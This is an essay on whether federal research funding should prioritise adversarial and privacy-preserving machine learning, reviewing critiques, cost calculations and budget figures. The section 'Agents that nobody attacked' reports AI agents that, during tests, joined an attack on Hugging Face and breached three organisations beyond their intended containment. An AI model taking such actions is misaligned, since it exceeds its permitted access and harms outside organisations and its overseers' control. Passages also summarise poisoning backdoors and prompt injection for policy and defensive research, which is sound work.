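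The critics' most useful finding is that research often overlooks the practical conditions of an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of the 88 on adversarial machine learning, 78 considered only deep learning, three gave an attack's cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's own time. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues add in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model alone, whereas in practice it is part of a larger system. A federal programme could require applicants to say who would carry out an attack, how much money and time it would take, and what easier route the attacker could use instead.

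The answer depends on the attacker, even for a single model. Raff and colleagues observe that an intruder who wants to change a patient's diagnosis would find it far easier to alter the medical record than the scan. That is true of someone already inside the hospital's network, but a fraudster who submits his own scan from outside can't reach the record, so altering the scan may be his only option.

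### A decade of broken defences

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise a more fundamental objection in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Researchers have not solved even the simple problem of defending against small changes to images, and have moved on to language models, where problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. The paper warns that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress.

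An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change to the image produces a wrong label, but "harmful output" from a language model has no exact definition, and nothing limits the text an attacker may write. Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an attack worked, which can make a defence look more effective than it is. If the defence includes a filter similar to the judge, it blocks the outputs the judge would mark as harmful and lets through the harmful outputs the judge would miss. Developers also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a result.

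Rando and colleagues check six research areas against seven such difficulties. Poisoning has all seven, prompt injection has six, and membership inference has three. Some prompt injection goals are still easy to measure, because it is clear whether an agent sent the attacker's email. Rando and colleagues also consider rigorous poisoning experiments on leading models infeasible, since one training run can cost millions of dollars. Smaller experiments are possible, as the 250-document study shows.

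They discuss several replies to their own argument:

- The problems may look harder only because researchers have stopped studying toy versions and taken on real security. Rando and colleagues present this as a serious alternative view.
- Newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be true on average, but say that resistance to the strongest attacks has barely improved.
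- Layers of filters and monitoring may make failures rare enough. They agree that these layers protect users, but warn that complicated and secret systems keep outsiders from testing them properly.

The results of adaptive attacks on language-model defences support their pessimism. They don't recommend giving up, but they want researchers to state in each paper whether it demonstrates a real danger or advances scientific understanding, and to study small, exactly defined problems when the aim is understanding. A funding agency that took this advice would fund less work on general-purpose defences and more on problems whose solutions other people can check.

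Privacy research is less affected by this problem, since differential privacy already provides an exact definition and a proof. Some of the problem remains, because duplicates in web text make it hard to separate one record from another, as Rando and colleagues point out.

### Protecting the system instead of the model

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations would do better to redesign the system around a model than to make the model robust. They compare the two by counting errors. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model does as well on attacks as on honest inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The two models then break even when

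z = A × p

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate on legitimate scans and 1% of scans are attacks, then out of 10,000 scans it misreads 495 legitimate ones and all 100 attacks, for a total of 595. A robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate overall to make no more errors than that.

A successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary error. The same comparison gives the ratio between these harms at which robustness becomes worthwhile. The table assumes an ordinary model with 95% accuracy and covers accuracy losses of two points and 7.6 points. The larger figure is the average loss for robust CIFAR-10 models under the main test.

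| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost ratio needed if robustness loses 2 points | Cost ratio needed if it loses 7.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 2.1 | 8.6 |
| 0.1% | 21 | 87 |
| 0.01% | 215 | 870 |

If one scan in 1,000 is an attack and robustness lowers accuracy by 7.6 points, a successful attack must do 87 times as much harm as an ordinary misreading for robustness to be worthwhile. The true figure would be higher, because robust models also fail against many attacks and cost more to train.

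Raff and colleagues prefer cheaper measures. An organisation can digitally sign each training record and its label so that any later change is obvious. It can also require a credit card to use the service, retrain regularly so that old attacks stop working, and have experts recheck a random sample of predictions. Raff and colleagues examined eight well-known attacks and found robust models most useful after a thief has stolen data or code, and when customers can reverse-engineer the product, as with an antivirus program that runs on home computers.

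Their calculation is sound, but their estimates of risk come from their own judgement, and later evidence counts against two of those estimates. They consider model theft unrealistic because a competitor could more easily build its own model, yet Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges in the copying campaigns it reported. They also doubt that poisoning is worthwhile if it requires changing a lot of data, but 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor.

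Even if Raff and colleagues are right about most organisations, safer system design is itself a subject for research. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) lists system-level security among three main lines of defence against prompt injection. Raff and colleagues also complain that researchers have no ready benchmarks for studying an entire system. Their objection is a good reason to change what a federal programme funds, but it strengthens the case for having one.

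### Privacy methods that few organisations use

Critics could also say that getting more people to use privacy methods matters more than further research. Raff and colleagues treat differential privacy as a proven tool that is easy to add to a model's interface. Fatima says that new companies are more exposed to data leaks because they have less money to spend on defences such as differential privacy, and recommends programmes to help them. If lack of use is the main problem, free software and trained staff would do more good than new theory.

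This is persuasive for published statistics, where the methods are mature, but much less so for models. Adding noise to a model's answers protects the training data, but each answer uses some of the privacy budget. If each answer has an ε of 0.01, the total for a customer who sends 100,000 scans is 1,000 by simple addition. Tighter accounting, with a δ of 0.00001, gives about 25, still far too large to limit membership inference.

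Raff and colleagues also suggest grouping rare classes into a single "other" category, because common events are easier to keep private. A shop could group rarely bought products this way, but the hospitals can't do the same with rare tumours, since finding them is part of the model's purpose.

Large privacy-preserving models still lag well behind ordinary ones, and cryptographic methods are too slow for normal use of a language model. Training users or publicizing the methods would not remove those limits. The objection therefore supports splitting the money between helping users where the methods already work and funding research where they don't.

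### Models and computers that universities lack

Industry produced 87 of the AI models that Stanford's AI Index identified as notable in 2025, and academia produced one, according to the Paris Peace Forum. The forum consulted researchers and funders in ten countries and found that developers can withdraw independent researchers' access to leading models. Tests that resemble real operations need a lot of computing power, and a team with little of it will understate what a system can do. Few people understand both machine learning and practical security, and large laboratories offer them better pay and computers.

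A grant that pays only for salaries may therefore fund research on models that nobody uses any more. Yet some of the most useful work needed no frontier model. Four researchers proposed differential privacy before modern language models existed, and the attack that stole keys from server chips used equipment costing less than $1,000. University researchers can also publish unwelcome findings about a company's product more freely than the company's own staff can, provided the company doesn't control their access to it.

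This objection affects how a programme should be designed more than whether to have one. Grants have to come with access to models and computing power, as DARPA and NSF have promised for AI Forge. Slow funding is another difficulty. One American philanthropic funder told the Paris Peace Forum that getting from the call for proposals to payment took five months at best, and several researchers said their threat scenarios had gone out of date while they were still preparing a project. Slow funding suits lasting theory and shared test beds better than studies of current models.

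### Agents that nobody attacked

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

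These agents were pursuing tasks their own developers had set, in test environments that failed to contain them. No outside attacker had misled them. Adversarial machine learning would not have addressed the main cause, and differential privacy and secure computation are unrelated to it. The incidents therefore do not support the case for either field.

Research on limiting what an agent can access would help both when a stranger's email misleads the agent and when it goes too far by itself. But the incidents mainly support work on controlling and monitoring agents, which competes with adversarial and privacy-preserving machine learning for the same money.

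### Funding the two fields together

The premises about reliance and weaknesses support prioritizing adversarial machine learning, while the premise about sensitive data supports prioritizing privacy-preserving machine learning. The claims about underinvestment and public research apply to both fields. Together, these premises could justify two priorities, but none of them is a reason to combine the fields in one programme.

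The argument for making both fields a federal research priority has to rest on how they affect each other. Defences from one can weaken those from the other, and a researcher funded to improve one defence has little reason to measure its effect on the others. McDaniel and colleagues put model security and privacy in the same research agenda and complain that separate communities study related problems, but they still give the two topics separate chapters.

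The Paris Peace Forum found that work between AI safety and cybersecurity rarely has an institutional home or its own budget. It cites evidence that proposals succeed less often the more interdisciplinary they are, and that this disadvantage shrinks when reviewers are not organised by discipline. The comparison is imperfect because adversarial and privacy research are closer to each other than AI safety and cybersecurity are. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning includes privacy attacks, and NSF's Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace programme is broad enough to fund both areas.

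Joint funding therefore makes sense for a fairly short list of problems, including checking hidden updates for poison, proving that guarantees still hold when combined, and attacking complete systems that use several defences. The hospitals need all three. For faster homomorphic encryption or better defences against prompt injection, a joint programme would mostly encourage applicants to add superficial material about the other field to their proposals.

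### What a priority would displace

Making both areas a priority would take money from other research unless total funding grew, and the administration's 2026 request would have cut funding for cybersecurity and privacy research by 40%, to $502.9 million. If Congress had accepted that total but kept the part that agencies also count as AI research at its 2025 level of $199.9 million, that part would have risen from 24% of the total to 40%. Funding for everything else would have fallen by about 52%, from $633.9 million to $303.0 million. The AI figure is only a rough guide.

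Much of the "everything else" protects ordinary software and networks. Musser and colleagues argue that the many flaws in ordinary software are no excuse for neglecting AI. That is reasonable while budgets are growing. When budgets shrink, the evidence that attackers prefer simple means matters more, because an attacker who can't guess a password may have to try something harder. Research on ordinary security also protects the systems that models run on.

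A badly designed priority could also displace better work within the two fields. Musser and colleagues report that, by some counts, adversarial machine learning makes up less than 1% of academic AI research, and much of it concerns adversarial examples that may not resemble plausible attacks. The Paris Peace Forum warns that new money tends to strengthen existing networks of collaborators more than it widens the range of questions. An agency that doubled the budget could get twice as many papers on pixel changes and still not fund the tests of whole systems that the hospitals need.
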